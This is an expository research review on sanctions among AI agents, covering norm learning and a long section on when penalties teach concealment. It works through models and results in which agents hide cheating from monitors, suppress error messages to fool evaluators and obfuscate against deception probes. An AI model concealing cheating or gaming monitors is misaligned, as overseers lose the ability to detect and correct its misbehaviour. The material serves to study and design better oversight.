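A sanction can change the agent that receives it, the agents that see or hear about it, or both. An offender's prompt can determine how it responds. In *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM-Agent Societies* (2025), agents chose between cheap meals, which were better for the group, and expensive ones. Those with a "reluctant cooperator" strategy in their prompt chose expensive meals at first and switched after others punished them. These agents followed their strategy, just as Anchor followed its profile. Neither case shows how an agent with an ordinary goal would respond to a penalty if its prompt left that decision to the agent.

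Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional AI*, came closer to that case. Their agents ran pairs of competing firms and sought profit by choosing how much of several products to sell. The firms could collude by dividing the products between them. In one version, the agents received a written ban on collusion. In another, software checked the market results for signs of collusion and imposed sanctions from a published list, but the agents could still choose their quantities freely. Severe collusion occurred in 50% of runs with neither measure and 5.6% of runs with sanctions. The ban alone brought no reliable improvement.

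The penalties lowered the profit these agents were seeking, which may explain why they responded and Anchor didn't. The software also imposed sanctions without needing a victim's report. But the agents could read about the sanctions in advance, so the drop in collusion doesn't show that any firm changed because it had been sanctioned. Researchers could test this by comparing firms' behaviour before and after their first sanction with that of similar firms that avoided one by chance.

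In CoordX World, any benefit came from the nine agents that mostly escaped sanctions. In Study 2, they committed 39 crimes without enforcement, 18 with witness proof and 9 with certain proof. Study 3 had no town without enforcement, but they again committed fewer crimes with certain proof, 11 compared with 28. They rarely offended in any version, averaging less than one crime each per run even without enforcement, so a few incidents could change the totals considerably.

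Seeing others punished probably isn't the main reason for the drop in Study 2. The towns with certain proof had fewer sanctions than those with witness proof (11 compared with 17), but the nine also committed fewer crimes there. The announcement is a more likely explanation, because agents in the certain-proof towns read that a reported crime would always be proven, while agents in the witness-proof towns read only that it might be. Hyland-Wood and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of certain proof from the effect of announcing it. In the purchasing experiment, models complied more after reading about another office's fine, but they complied almost as much after reading that the office had passed an audit.

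An experiment could separate these effects by giving every agent the same announcement and varying who learns of each sanction: only the offender, only the other agents, everyone or nobody. The sanction would have to leave the offender as able to offend as before. If offenders improved only when they could read about their own sanction, reading the record must have changed their behaviour. If the other agents improved only when they could read about an offender's sanction, the example affected them beyond any effect of the announcement.

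## Does what agents learn from sanctions carry over to new situations?

Whether a lesson carries over depends on what has changed and on how the agent learned it. In a recent test called NormGym, the best language model followed an unfamiliar norm almost as often in a new building as in the one where it had learned the norm, though it failed nearly half the time in both. Networks trained with reinforcement learning on the same norms rarely succeeded in the familiar building and almost never in a new one.

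### What can be new?

An agent can cope with one kind of change and fail at another:

| What changes | Example | What the agent needs |
|---|---|---|
| The place | An agent that learned in a café to leave by the left door enters a bank | A rule that doesn't depend on the old map |
| The partners | A delivery robot meets robots from another company | Behaviour that doesn't depend on its old partners' habits |
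| The norm | The group starts punishing those who use the left door | A way to find out what the group punishes now |
| The punishers | Everyone who could penalise the agent has left | A reason to comply that doesn't depend on being penalised, if its restraint is meant to last |

The agents in the poisonous-berry world kept avoiding the taboo berry even when they were alone and no one could punish them. But this habit would hurt them if the group made a different colour taboo. According to the researchers, the agents' skill at hitting marked agents carried over to a new taboo more easily than their avoidance did. The Q-learning sellers lost most of their high prices when they met a new partner.

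### Why can't a fixed policy learn from a new penalty?

Researchers usually freeze a network's weights when training ends. The agent then draws each action from

$$\pi_\theta(a_t \mid o_1,\dots,o_t),$$

where $o_1,\dots,o_t$ are its observations so far and $\theta$ stands for the fixed weights. A new penalty can therefore affect the agent only through its observations. Suppose a frozen policy steals apples worth 5 points each, and the group starts to fine thieves 20 points. If nothing the agent observes reflects the fine, it will lose 15 points on every theft and never stop.

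Even if an agent observes the fine, it won't change its behavior unless training taught it to respond to such signals, as an agent from 2022 shows.

*Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data* (2022) describes an agent that had to visit coloured spheres in an order that changed between episodes. It gained reward for visiting a correct sphere and lost reward for visiting a wrong one. In some episodes, a guide showed the correct order and then disappeared partway through. The agent learned to follow the guide and remember the route. When the researchers introduced a guide that took a wrong route, the agent followed it and repeated the wrong route after the guide had gone.

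In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), Shah, Varma and colleagues tested the same agent with a guide that always went the wrong way and never left. The agent's observations included its past rewards, so it could see that it was being penalised. It kept following the guide anyway and did far worse than an agent that moved at random. Shah and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation. The agent kept its skills in the new situation but used them for a goal its designers hadn't intended, even though they had rewarded it correctly throughout training.

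Every guide in training had known the correct order, so following the guide and seeking out the right spheres produced the same actions. Nothing in training favoured an agent that would abandon its guide after a penalty. The proposed remedy is to train with a wider range of guides, but Shah and colleagues point out that designers then have to anticipate every kind of variety that will matter later. The same problem could arise with norms. An agent that trains among well-behaved neighbours may learn to copy them rather than to avoid what they punish, and its designers wouldn't notice until the neighbours misbehaved.

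### Familiar worlds with unfamiliar partners

Designers can't train an agent with every other agent it will meet. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021) addresses this problem with more than 80 tests across 21 simulated worlds. Agents train together in one world, then their weights are frozen and they meet strangers in that same world. The strangers are a minority in some tests and the majority in others, where the agent being tested may have to pick up their conventions as it goes. *Melting Pot 2.0* (2022) kept this design, which assumes that agents already know the world they are tested in.

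Good results with training partners often failed to carry over to strangers. In one game, players can aim for a large reward that requires their partner's cooperation or settle for a smaller, safer one. Agents trained with a standard method scored 29.8 with their training partners if each learned from its own reward, and 26.0 if they all shared their rewards. Among strangers who mostly played safe, the agents trained on their own rewards still scored 28.6, but those trained on shared rewards scored only 6.6. Leibo and colleagues explain that the agents trained on shared rewards had only learned to cooperate with other cooperators, so others could exploit them.

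In a version of the prisoner's dilemma, one visitor joins seven strangers who cooperate until partners have defected on them twice, then defect against everyone until the episode ends. Leibo and colleagues think the best plan is probably to cooperate until near the end and then defect, when it is too late for the strangers to retaliate. Visitors trained on their own rewards scored 52.3 in this test, not far below the 60.8 of an agent trained specifically for it.

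This result doesn't establish that the visitors anticipated retaliation, because the same visitors scored only 30.9 among strangers who cooperated whatever happened. If only fear of retaliation had kept them from exploiting others, they would probably have earned more where nobody retaliated. Researchers would have to look at when the visitors defected to find out whether they were deterred.

High scores among unfamiliar agents can also mislead, because they may reflect knowledge of the environment. In *Beyond the high score*, Tešić, Zhao and colleagues (2025) analysed a contest in which 23 teams entered agents for 51 unseen Melting Pot tests. The leading entries were more likely to score well in tests that required no cooperative abilities, and the winner used a hard-coded policy designed for particular environments.

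*Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) reports on a similar 2024 contest for language-model agents. The agents averaged 0.426 on a scale from 0 (the worst possible result) to 1 (the best). Their expected score was 10 to 20 percentage points lower in scenarios that required skills such as following conventions or discouraging antisocial behaviour. Every agent ran on Gemma 2 9B, a small model, so the scores are weak evidence of what larger models can do. Several participants reported much better results on the practice scenarios, which suggests that they had tuned their agents to them.

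### Learning a new norm in 200 steps

In these contests, an agent could fail for many reasons besides not knowing the norm. NormGym, by Li and colleagues, tests more directly whether an agent can discover what a group punishes. A newcomer enters a simulated café with five to nine scripted agents, most of whom follow a norm that nobody explains to the newcomer. The 50 norms fall into four families:

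- where agents may go, such as never leaving by the left door (12 norms)
- how or when they may move, such as only on even-numbered turns (11 norms)
- how they must queue, such as in a zigzag (16 norms)
- how they share seats, doors and areas, such as at most two agents in a marked zone (11 norms)

An agent that breaks the norm still completes its move. A red cross visible to everyone then marks it for one step, and it loses 20 points. The newcomer earns 10 points for each of its two goals, such as ordering at the counter and then leaving, so a single violation cancels the reward for the whole task. It also loses 0.1 points for every step and 5 for a collision.

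The newcomer has 200 steps to learn. At each step, a language model writes down its best guess at the norm and how confident it is. Its final guess then goes into its prompt for six tests and can't be revised. Three tests take place in the café, with new starting positions and goals, and three in an unfamiliar building, such as a library or a bank. The shortest route always breaks the norm, so an agent can't comply by accident while heading straight for its goals. To succeed, it has to reach both goals without breaking the norm.

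| Newcomer | Success in the café | Success in a new building | Goals reached in the café |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 55.3% | 51.3% | 95.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44.0% | 40.7% | 86.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.0% | 16.7% | 90.3% |
| Four small open models | 0–3.3% | 0–4.0% | 3.0–49.7% |
| Reinforcement learner, simple network | 8.0% | 2.0% | 10.7% |
| Reinforcement learner, convolutional network | 12.7% | 2.0% | 16.0% |
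| People (best result for each norm) | 88.0% | 88.0% | 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, told the norm | 90.7% | 88.7% | 99.7% |
| Planner that ignores the norm | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The new building made little difference to the two best models. Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 83 of 150 tests in the café and 77 of 150 elsewhere, a gap that could be due to chance, so most of its failures must have another cause. It may have failed to work out what the norms were, as GPT-5.6 Sol often did. Telling GPT-5.6 Sol the norm more than doubled its success rate. For queueing norms, the rate rose from 20.8% to 91.7%, which shows that the model could follow most of these norms when it knew them.

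The human figures show that people can solve the tasks, but not how well a typical person would do. Fifty people each tried two norms from a set of 25, so about four people attempted each norm, and Li and colleagues counted only the best result.

A newcomer could also succeed by copying the others without understanding the norm. To test for this, the researchers took eight norms on which GPT-5.6 Sol had a perfect record and gave the scripted agents an extra habit that nobody punished, such as all using the same exit. The model kept its perfect record on six norms and did worse on the other two, both of which forbade using a particular door. In one of these, the other agents kept pausing, and the model inferred rules about queueing and right of way.

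The penalties stay in force during the tests, so NormGym doesn't show what a newcomer would do once nobody punished violations.

### Do models learn from other agents' penalties?

Li and colleagues had a language model score every written guess against the true norm. The stronger models' guesses improved quickly during the first 50 steps and then levelled off, even though the models kept breaking the norm and being penalised. Guesses improved most after a model's own violation, less after it saw another agent's violation, and hardly at all after it saw others comply.

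In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol believed that agents mustn't move within six squares of one from another social group. Over the next 56 steps, other agents made 173 such moves without being penalised. The model gave up its belief only when one of its own moves was penalised.

An agent that learns this way has to break a rule to discover it, and so does every newcomer. Learning by watching others would avoid these violations. Most of the human participants said they relied on what they saw others do, or equally on that and their own violations.

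Part of the gap may come from how the researchers presented the evidence. They used words in the prompt to report when the model had been penalised, and its memory kept up to five of its own older penalties. Another agent's penalty appeared as a red cross in the image for one step. The published memory format doesn't record that cross, so the model could look it up later only if its own notes mentioned it. Recording every agent's penalties in the same words would make the comparison fairer. The format can't fully explain the 173 ignored moves, though, because the prompt listed every agent's position at each step.

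Models also invented rules. When the researchers split Claude Opus 5's final guesses into separate rules, 43% had no basis in the norm and another 29% restated the instructions. In one case, the model described the required queue correctly but wrongly added that agents had to avoid areas around the doorways. A newcomer with such beliefs can pass the tests, since being too careful breaks no norm. If it could punish others, it might penalise them for breaking rules that don't exist.

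### What did fine-tuning change?

Li and colleagues then trained a small model, Qwen3-VL-4B, on 33 of the norms and tested it on the other 17. The exercises included picking the true norm from a list, choosing a permitted action, and judging whether another agent's move would break the norm.

The model got better at all of these exercises, including with norms it hadn't trained on. Training on permitted actions and judgements together raised its accuracy from 26.0% to 56.9% on actions and from 53.4% to 83.6% on judgements. But in the full café test, this training raised its success rate only from 0% to 13.7% (7 of 51 tests), and no other training raised it above 3.9%. The model's guesses still barely changed after it saw other agents penalised.

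These norms were also similar to the ones in training. For example, a model trained on a norm of leaving by the left door might face one of leaving by the bottom door. The results therefore provide little evidence about entirely new kinds of norms. The effect of the judgement exercise is also hard to isolate because, of the two models trained on judgements, only the one trained on both exercises had already practised on successful runs.

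### When penalties teach an agent to stand still

The reinforcement learners in NormGym learned by updating their weights. Li and colleagues trained a separate network from scratch for each norm. Training in the café lasted a million steps, 5,000 times as many as a language model had. The networks still succeeded in only 8.0% or 12.7% of café tests, depending on their design, and in 2.0% of tests elsewhere.

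The researchers also trained both network designs without the penalties for violations and collisions. These networks reached 100% and 98.3% of their goals in the café, compared with 10.7% and 16.0% for the penalised networks. Yet the penalties raised the share of tests completed without a violation only from 6.7% to 8.0% for one design and from 8.7% to 12.7% for the other.

The penalised networks often stood still instead of finding permitted routes. They waited on about 55% of steps, and in about a fifth of the tests they waited on every step. The rewards help explain this. With a discount factor of 0.99, a network loses about 9 points by waiting for 200 steps, less than half of what it loses for one immediate violation. Until it has found a permitted route to its goals, it does better by waiting than by making a move likely to draw a penalty. But it is unlikely to find such a route if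 it rarely moves.

An experimenter who counted only violations could mistake this for successful deterrence. Li and colleagues removed both penalties together, so the agents may have waited partly to avoid collisions.

Norms explain only part of the networks' failure in new buildings. Even without penalties, the networks reached just 23.7% and 34.3% of their goals there, which means much of what they had learned about getting around was specific to the café.

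### Inferring a rule from what others avoid

Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan (2024), in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*, built agents that learn from the kind of evidence the language models neglected. A learner watches three experienced agents in a world with apples, separate territories and a river that needs cleaning. It starts with a list of 68 possible rules, such as a ban on entering a square with apples in somebody else's territory. It gives each rule $\nu$ a probability and updates it after every action $a$ it sees:

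$$P(\nu \mid a) \propto P(a \mid \nu)\,P(\nu), \qquad P(a \mid \nu) \propto e^{Q^{\nu}(s,a)}.$$

Here $Q^{\nu}(s,a)$ is the value of the action to an agent that follows rule $\nu$ and counts breaking it as a loss. The learner therefore expects others to take rewarding actions unless a rule forbids them.

Suppose an agent comes across an apple in somebody else's territory. Taking it is worth 1 point, walking past is worth 0, and breaking the rule would cost a follower of the rule 3 points. Without the rule, the agent walks past with probability $1/(1+e^{1}) = 0.27$. With the rule, taking the apple is worth $1-3=-2$, so the agent walks past with probability $1/(1+e^{-2}) = 0.88$. If the learner starts out 5% sure of the rule and sees the agent walk past, its new belief is

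$$\frac{0.88\times 0.05}{0.88\times 0.05 + 0.27\times 0.95} \approx 0.15.$$

After five such events, the learner assigns the rule a 95% probability, the level at which Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan count a rule as learned. It reaches that level without anyone breaking the rule or being punished.

If the learner then sees one agent take the apple, its belief falls to 76%. Three more thefts would bring it to about 1%. By the same arithmetic, a Bayesian learner would have dropped GPT-5.6 Sol's mistaken rule long before the 173rd move. But the method doesn't include sanctions, so it treats every violation as evidence against the norm, even if the group then punishes the offender. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan suggest adding sanctions, since a sanction is evidence that a norm exists as well as a reason to comply.

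The learner picked up most of the group's five norms within 300 steps, while earlier reinforcement learners needed millions. By the end it had accepted, on average, about four true norms (83% of the total) and nine false ones, so only 32% of the rules it accepted were true. Some of the false rules overlapped with true ones. Others described things that never happened. For example, the learner concluded that nobody may move when the river is more than 55% polluted, because the others cleaned the river before it got that dirty.

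The speed depends on what the designers supplied:

- The list of 68 rules already included the true ones, so the learner could never discover a 69th.
- The learner assumed that everyone followed the same norms.
- It could see every action, and it knew enough about the others' interests to predict what they would do without a norm.
- It had a built-in motive to obey any rule it believed in.

The language models in NormGym had no list of possible norms to choose from. They could write down any rule they could put into words, which made their task harder but let them learn norms that no designer had listed. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan tested their learners in only one world. A rule about other people's territory should apply on any map with territories, but they didn't test whether it carried over to a new one.

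One experiment tested whether norms survive a change of partners by gradually replacing the agents in a group of six with new ones that knew none of the norms. A ban on picking too many apples survived even when each agent lived for only 50 steps. Duties such as cleaning the river faded even when agents lived for 600 steps, partly because each duty applied to only two agents and newcomers had few chances to see it done.

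The ban could last because newcomers learned it from every agent that left the apples alone. Agents that learn from sanctions, by contrast, may forget a norm once nobody breaks it.

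## When does a penalty teach concealment instead of compliance?

A penalty falls only on detected violations, so an agent can avoid it by complying or by hiding what it does. An agent that predicts penalties accurately has reason to comply only where it expects them. But hiding a violation takes effort and may fail, so whether an agent learns to do it depends on how rewarding its other options are.

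### Four ways to handle a task

Hochberg (2026), in *Fixed or just hidden?*, compares these options for an agent in training. The agent gets a series of tasks, such as programming problems, and earns a reward of 1 for each one that it appears to complete. Some of the tasks have no honest solution. A monitor, often another AI model, inspects the agent's work for cheating. On each task the agent can:

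- work honestly, which costs effort $e$ and succeeds only if the task has a solution
- cheat openly, which costs $k$, and which the monitor detects with probability $d_O$
- cheat in a concealed way, which costs a further $c$, and which the monitor detects with a lower probability $d_K$
- report that the task can't be solved

Cheating counts as concealed if the monitor detects it less often, whether or not the agent intends to hide anything.

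At first, detection has no consequences. The developer then introduces a penalty, and cheating that the monitor detects loses its reward. Suppose the monitor detects 90% of open cheating and 30% of concealed cheating, cheating costs 0.05 and concealing it costs another 0.1. On a task with no honest solution, the agent's expected payoffs are:

| Action | Without the penalty | With the penalty | Example without | Example with |
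|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheat openly | $1-k$ | $1-d_O-k$ | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Cheat in a concealed way | $1-c-k$ | $1-d_K-c-k$ | 0.85 | 0.55 |
| Give up or report the problem | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Without the penalty, the agent does best to cheat openly, because hiding only adds effort. With the penalty, concealed cheating pays more than open cheating when $1-d_K-c-k > 1-d_O-k$, which simplifies to

$$d_O - d_K > c.$$

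So concealment beats open cheating whenever it lowers the chance of detection by more than it costs. In the example it lowers that chance by 0.6 and costs 0.1. Concealed cheating also has to beat giving up, which requires

$$1-d_K-c-k > 0.$$

Concealed cheating has a payoff of 0.55. The monitor would have to catch more than 85% of it to make that payoff negative through detection alone.

The developer may not notice that anything is wrong. The agent cheats on these tasks as often as before, but the monitor now flags 30% of attempts instead of 90%, so cheating appears to have fallen by two thirds.

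### How large must a fine be?

The penalty so far only takes away the reward. Suppose the developer adds a fine $\varphi$, measured in units of the reward, for every attempt the monitor flags. If the monitor never flags honest behaviour, concealed cheating becomes a losing choice when $\varphi d_K$ exceeds what it earned before the fine:

$$\varphi > \frac{0.55}{0.3} \approx 1.8.$$

With any fine between 0.06 and about 1.8 times the reward, the agent gains by hiding its cheating and loses by cheating openly. For example, a fine equal to the reward gives open cheating a payoff of −0.85 and concealed cheating a payoff of 0.25.

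False alarms raise the fine needed. If the monitor flags honest behaviour with probability $f$, an agent that gives up cheating still risks the fine, and the condition becomes $\varphi(d_K-f) > 0.55$. With a false-alarm rate of 0.1, the fine has to exceed 2.75. With a rate of 0.3, no fine works, because the monitor flags concealed cheating no more often than honest behaviour. Likewise, no fine could satisfy the deterrence condition when punishers penalized compliant agents as often as violators.

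To set the right fine, the developer needs to know $d_K$, but can't learn it from the monitor's flags. In Hochberg's main example, the monitor catches only 10% of concealed cheating, and the fine has to be more than 8.7 times the reward.

### Why would a penalty work at first?

Concealed cheating starts out rare, because nothing favoured it before the penalty. Hochberg models learning with the replicator equation from evolutionary biology,

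$$\frac{dy_a}{dt} = s\,y_a\,(u_a-\bar u),$$

where $y_a$ is how often the agent takes action $a$, $u_a$ is that action's payoff, $\bar u$ is the agent's average payoff and $s$ is the speed of learning on that kind of task. An action that pays more than average becomes more frequent, but it grows slowly while it is rare. In the example, concealed cheating overtakes open cheating after a time

$$\tau = \frac{\ln(y_O/y_K)}{s\,(d_O-d_K-c)}.$$

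This equation implies that even very rare concealment soon spreads. If open cheating is 1,000 times as common as concealed cheating when the penalty starts, instead of 100 times, $\tau$ increases by only half.

A neural network may take much longer to learn concealment, because it has to try concealed cheating before it can learn that this increases its reward. Hochberg also trained small networks on the same problem. When they began with concealed cheating in about 1% of cases, it took over after a median of 250 updates. When they began with 0.1%, the median was 18,450 updates, and in 7 of 20 runs concealment hadn't taken over by update 20,000. The outcome also depended on the training algorithm. So a penalty may succeed in practice because training ends before the agent finds a way around it, and the agent may still find one if training resumes.

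### Why does doubt about a task matter?

The payoff from honest work depends on whether the agent can do the task. Let $w$ be the agent's estimate of the probability that a task has no honest solution. The average payoff from honest work is then $(1-w)(1-e)$, while the payoff from cheating doesn't depend on $w$.

Suppose honest work costs 0.1. Before the penalty, the agent cheats openly even on tasks it is sure it can solve, since 0.95 beats 0.9. With the penalty, concealed cheating pays 0.55, so the agent conceals only when

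$$w > 1-\frac{0.55}{0.9} \approx 0.39.$$

If the agent sees a 20% chance that a task is impossible, honest work has an expected return of 0.72 and the agent does the work. At 60%, the expected return falls to 0.36 and the agent cheats and hides it. The same penalty therefore teaches compliance on some tasks and concealment on others. A fine equal to the reward would raise the threshold for cheating to about 72%, so the agent would cheat and hide it only when it was fairly sure that honest work would fail.

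An agent that can't tell possible tasks from impossible ones will treat them all alike. In one set of Hochberg's simulations, 30% of tasks were impossible and the agent couldn't tell which. After the penalty, it first became honest on every task. Later, concealed cheating spread to every task, including the 70% it could have solved. A developer who stopped checking after the first stage would have wrongly concluded that the penalty had worked.

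If penalties produce concealment in this way, it should be concentrated on tasks the agent doubts it can do. This is the model's most useful prediction because researchers can use it to decide which tasks to examine. Similar situations arise among agents that penalise one another. An agent that must deliver a quota it can't meet honestly gains nothing by complying, so if cheating is penalised, it must either fail or hide the violation better.

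### Removing the reward

Hochberg compares the penalty with two other measures. One is to ensure that cheating earns no reward, whether or not the monitor detects it, for instance by scoring programs on tests that the agent never sees. In the example, open cheating then yields −0.05 and concealed cheating −0.15, so the agent has no incentive to conceal it.

It is hard to find every flaw that rewards cheating. Developers tend to repair the flaws their monitors reveal, so the least visible kinds of cheating may be the only ones that still earn a reward. Agents are also slow to stop trying to cheat when the attempts have little downside.

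Agents that share an environment often can't use this measure. A developer can change what a test rewards, but a group of foragers can't make a stolen apple less nourishing. They can sometimes take the apple back, which has the same effect, but only if they know who has it.

### Paying for honest reports

The developer can instead keep the penalty and pay the agent an amount $r$ for correctly reporting that a task can't be solved. In the example, $r$ has to exceed 0.55, since that is what the agent would earn by hiding its cheating. The agent might then report tasks that are merely hard, so the developer checks a share $\sigma$ of the reports and pays nothing for false ones. A report pays

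$$r\,[1-\sigma(1-w)].$$

Suppose the payment is 0.7. What the agent does then depends on how many reports the developer checks:

| Share of reports checked | Works honestly if $w$ is | Conceals cheating if $w$ is | Reports the task if $w$ is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | below 0.28 | never | above 0.28 |
| 35% | below 0.39 | never | above 0.39 |
| 60% | below 0.39 | between 0.39 and 0.64 | above 0.64 |

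Checking too few reports lets the agent give up on tasks it could probably have done. But if too many are checked, an unsure agent goes back to concealment, because it risks getting nothing for an honest but mistaken report. The best share of reports to check, about 35%, again depends on how often the monitor misses concealed cheating.

Timing also mattered. When Hochberg's simulated networks received the penalty and the reward together, 50 of 100 were still concealing their cheating after 8,000 updates. When the reward came first, 98 of 100 ended up reporting. A likely reason is that most tasks had solutions, so the networks mostly learned that reporting earned less reward than working, and they had nearly stopped reporting by the time it could have replaced concealment.

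### Would more watchers help?

Several monitors can catch what one misses. If each independently detects 30% of concealed cheating, six together detect 88%, which is above the 85% needed to deter it without a fine. Five detect only 83%. But if a fifth of all concealed cheating falls in a blind spot that the monitors share, no number of them can detect more than 80%.

The same calculation applies to a group of agents watching one another. Six neighbours who each notice three violations in ten could deter hidden violations if they watch from different places and pass on what they see. If they all watch from the same side of a wall, together they will notice few more violations than one of them would alone.

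A monitor that plays no part in training can also help show whether a penalty has left concealed cheating behind. If it detects concealed cheating better than the training monitor does, and open cheating equally well, a higher share of flagged attempts suggests that concealed cheating remains. For example, if the outside monitor detects 60% of concealed cheating, the training monitor detects 30%, and 20% of all attempts involve concealed cheating, the share of attempts flagged by the outside monitor will be 6 percentage points higher. Equal shares are weaker evidence that no concealed cheating remains, because whatever hides cheating from one monitor may hide it from the other.

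### Evaluators who see only part of what happens

An agent can also benefit from concealment when nobody has set up a penalty for cheating. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) examines reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare an AI system's attempts at a task and training favours the attempts they prefer. In the paper's analysis, the evaluators see only part of what the system does and have to guess the rest.

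One of their examples is an assistant that installs software and can suppress error messages. Suppose a successful installation is worth 10 points, a failure with a visible error −5, a failure with a hidden error −8, and not trying 0. Installation succeeds half the time. When the evaluators see no message, they think there is a 10% chance that the assistant hid a failure and a 90% chance that it never tried.

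| What the assistant does | Average value as the evaluators see it | True average value |
|---|---|---|
| Tries and shows any errors | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Tries and hides any errors | 4.6 | 1.0 |

Training on this feedback favours hiding errors, although the true result is worse. It would favour openness if the evaluators thought that silence meant a hidden failure more than 62.5% of the time, because silence would then look worse to them than an error message.

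Lang and colleagues prove a general version. Let $J$ be a policy's true average value and $J_{\text{obs}}$ its average value as the evaluators see it. If training picks a policy with the highest $J_{\text{obs}}$, and that policy is truly worse than the best one available, then its difference $J_{\text{obs}}-J$ is larger than the best policy's. The evaluators either overestimate it more, which the researchers call deceptive inflation, or underestimate it less, which they call overjustification, or both. In overjustification, the agent gives up some real value to look good. For example, to prove that it did the work, an assistant might print long logs that the user doesn't want.

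The theorem assumes unlimited feedback, a policy that fits it perfectly, and a fixed relationship between what happened and what the evaluators see. It does not establish how often real training goes wrong, but it does mean that how a punisher interprets missing evidence matters. Members gain by removing evidence if the group treats its absence as compliance, but treating its absence as guilt makes honest members waste effort proving their innocence.

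A partial remedy is to build the evaluators' limited view into the learning process. This method found the best policy in three of four small test cases where ordinary training had failed to find it. In the fourth, the feedback didn't contain enough information to tell a good policy from a deceptive one.

### What happens in actual training?

OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) reports on a model that was penalised in training whenever a monitor flagged it. The model cheated less than an unpenalised one, but the monitor missed almost all of the cheating that remained.

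Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, a different group from the NormGym researchers, compared fixed monitors with one that kept learning. They trained small language models on three kinds of task in which deception could raise the reward. In one, the model played a professional who had made a mistake or had a hidden aim, and a user then asked about it. A separate model that took no part in the training judged how often the agent deceived the user:

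| Model in training | No monitor | Fixed monitor giving a verdict | Fixed monitor giving a written critique | Monitor that kept learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 93% | 87% | 60% | 6% |
| Qwen3 4B | 77% | 80% | 22% | 9% |
| Qwen3 8B | 31% | 80% | 97% | 7% |

Penalties from a fixed monitor reduced deception in three of the six comparisons and were followed by more deception in the other three, though the increase was large only with the largest model. Under the monitor that gave a verdict, deception first fell and then rose sharply, as Hochberg's model would predict when concealment starts out rare.

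The learning monitor did far better. It earned reward for each accusation that a third model could confirm from the record, and lost reward for unsupported accusations and missed deception. In the other two tasks, which tempted agents to use forbidden tools, it nearly eliminated their use. The monitor worked even when it was a smaller model than the agent. In Hochberg's terms, $d_K$ is then no longer fixed, because the monitor learns to detect each new form of concealment as it appears.

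Hochberg also reviewed nine earlier experiments in which training or evolution discouraged detected misbehaviour. In one, by Cundy and Gleave, language models lost reward when a lie detector flagged their answers. They deceived in over 85% of responses when the detector was less accurate, but answered honestly when it was more accurate or when there were tighter limits on how far training could change them. In another, a researcher eliminated digital organisms that copied themselves faster than their parents in a test environment. The organisms evolved to recognise the test and copy themselves more slowly during it. Both results fit the model, but none of the nine experiments measured the model's costs and detection probabilities or checked whether agents concealed more on tasks they doubted they could solve.

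### Did higher penalties produce more hidden failures?

One large set of results points the other way. Hochberg reanalysed 266 training runs from *The Obfuscation Atlas*, a study by other researchers. In these runs, two language models, with 8 and 12 billion parameters, learned to write programs. They earned reward for passing a visible test, while further tests remained hidden. They lost reward when a probe, a small detector that reads a model's internal activity, gave them a high score for deception. The researchers varied the strength of this penalty.

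A program written only to satisfy the visible test will pass it and fail the rest. Hochberg therefore looked at the gap between the share of programs that passed the visible test and the share that passed every test. The original study treated a gap above 30 percentage points as the mark of a deceptive policy. Including 29 comparable runs without a penalty, such gaps occurred this often:

| Strength of the penalty | Runs with a gap above 30 points | Share |
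|---|---|---|
| None | 21 of 29 | 72% |
| 1 | 46 of 86 | 53% |
| 3 | 31 of 90 | 34% |
| 10 | 13 of 90 | 14% |

Stronger penalties went with fewer failures on tests the models couldn't see, so much of the improvement was probably real. This counts against any simple rule that penalties lead to concealment. The trend doesn't refute Hochberg's model, in which a large enough fine can make hidden cheating unprofitable too, but Hochberg says the reanalysis doesn't test that model. The penalties applied throughout training rather than after someone found a failure, and the records don't show what the models believed about their tasks. A gap can also come from ordinary programming mistakes.

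In the same runs, a low probe score was almost no guide to how a model behaved. In one check, Hochberg set a cutoff for each model and probe, using the runs that training had kept closest to the original model, and applied it to the other 212. Of these, 168 scored low enough to pass. Gaps above 30 points occurred in 44% of the runs that passed, compared with 42% of all 212. A second check, which ran the same probe on the same text with the original, untrained model, was more informative. Only 100 runs passed both checks, and 21% of those had large gaps.

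We can't attribute these misleading scores to the penalty alone, because the models' internal activity also changed during training without it. Keeping a model very close to its original version during training also helped, and the gaps then stayed below 10 points with or without a penalty.

### Do agents hide violations from peers who punish?

Almost all of the evidence so far comes from training a single agent against a monitor that its designer controls. Hochberg's model and the 266 runs each have one agent, and the theorem about evaluators concerns one policy. There seems to be no published experiment in which agents first break a norm openly and then learn to hide the violations because their peers punish them. Chelărescu (2021), in *Deception in Social Learning*, asked whether an agent that competes with its group could deceive the others when agents can change one another's rewards,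 but the question still appears to be open for penalties.

Most multi-agent experiments give agents little chance to hide violations. The berry world marks every violator, and Ye and Steinhardt's fishing agents can see one another's past harvests. Okamoto and colleagues' purchasing models had no reason to hide their violations, and they usually mentioned the rule they were breaking.

The closest evidence comes from games with a secret enemy. In *Hidden Agenda* (2022), agents trained from scratch play as a crew with one hidden impostor, whom the others can vote out. Training led to three different outcomes: the crew won mainly by finishing its tasks, the crew won mainly by voting out the impostor, or the impostor won. Sarkar, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models for Social Deduction with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained language models to play the crew in a similar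 game, Among Us. Crews that also earned reward for messages that helped others identify the impostor won twice as often as crews trained in the ordinary way. Agents can apparently expose more by sharing what they have seen.

An impostor that stays in the game longer by avoiding suspicion is hiding from peers who punish. But the game gives it a secret, hostile role from the start, so we can't tell whether the threat of a vote taught it to hide. To test this, researchers could train impostors in a version without voting and see whether they attack in front of witnesses more often.

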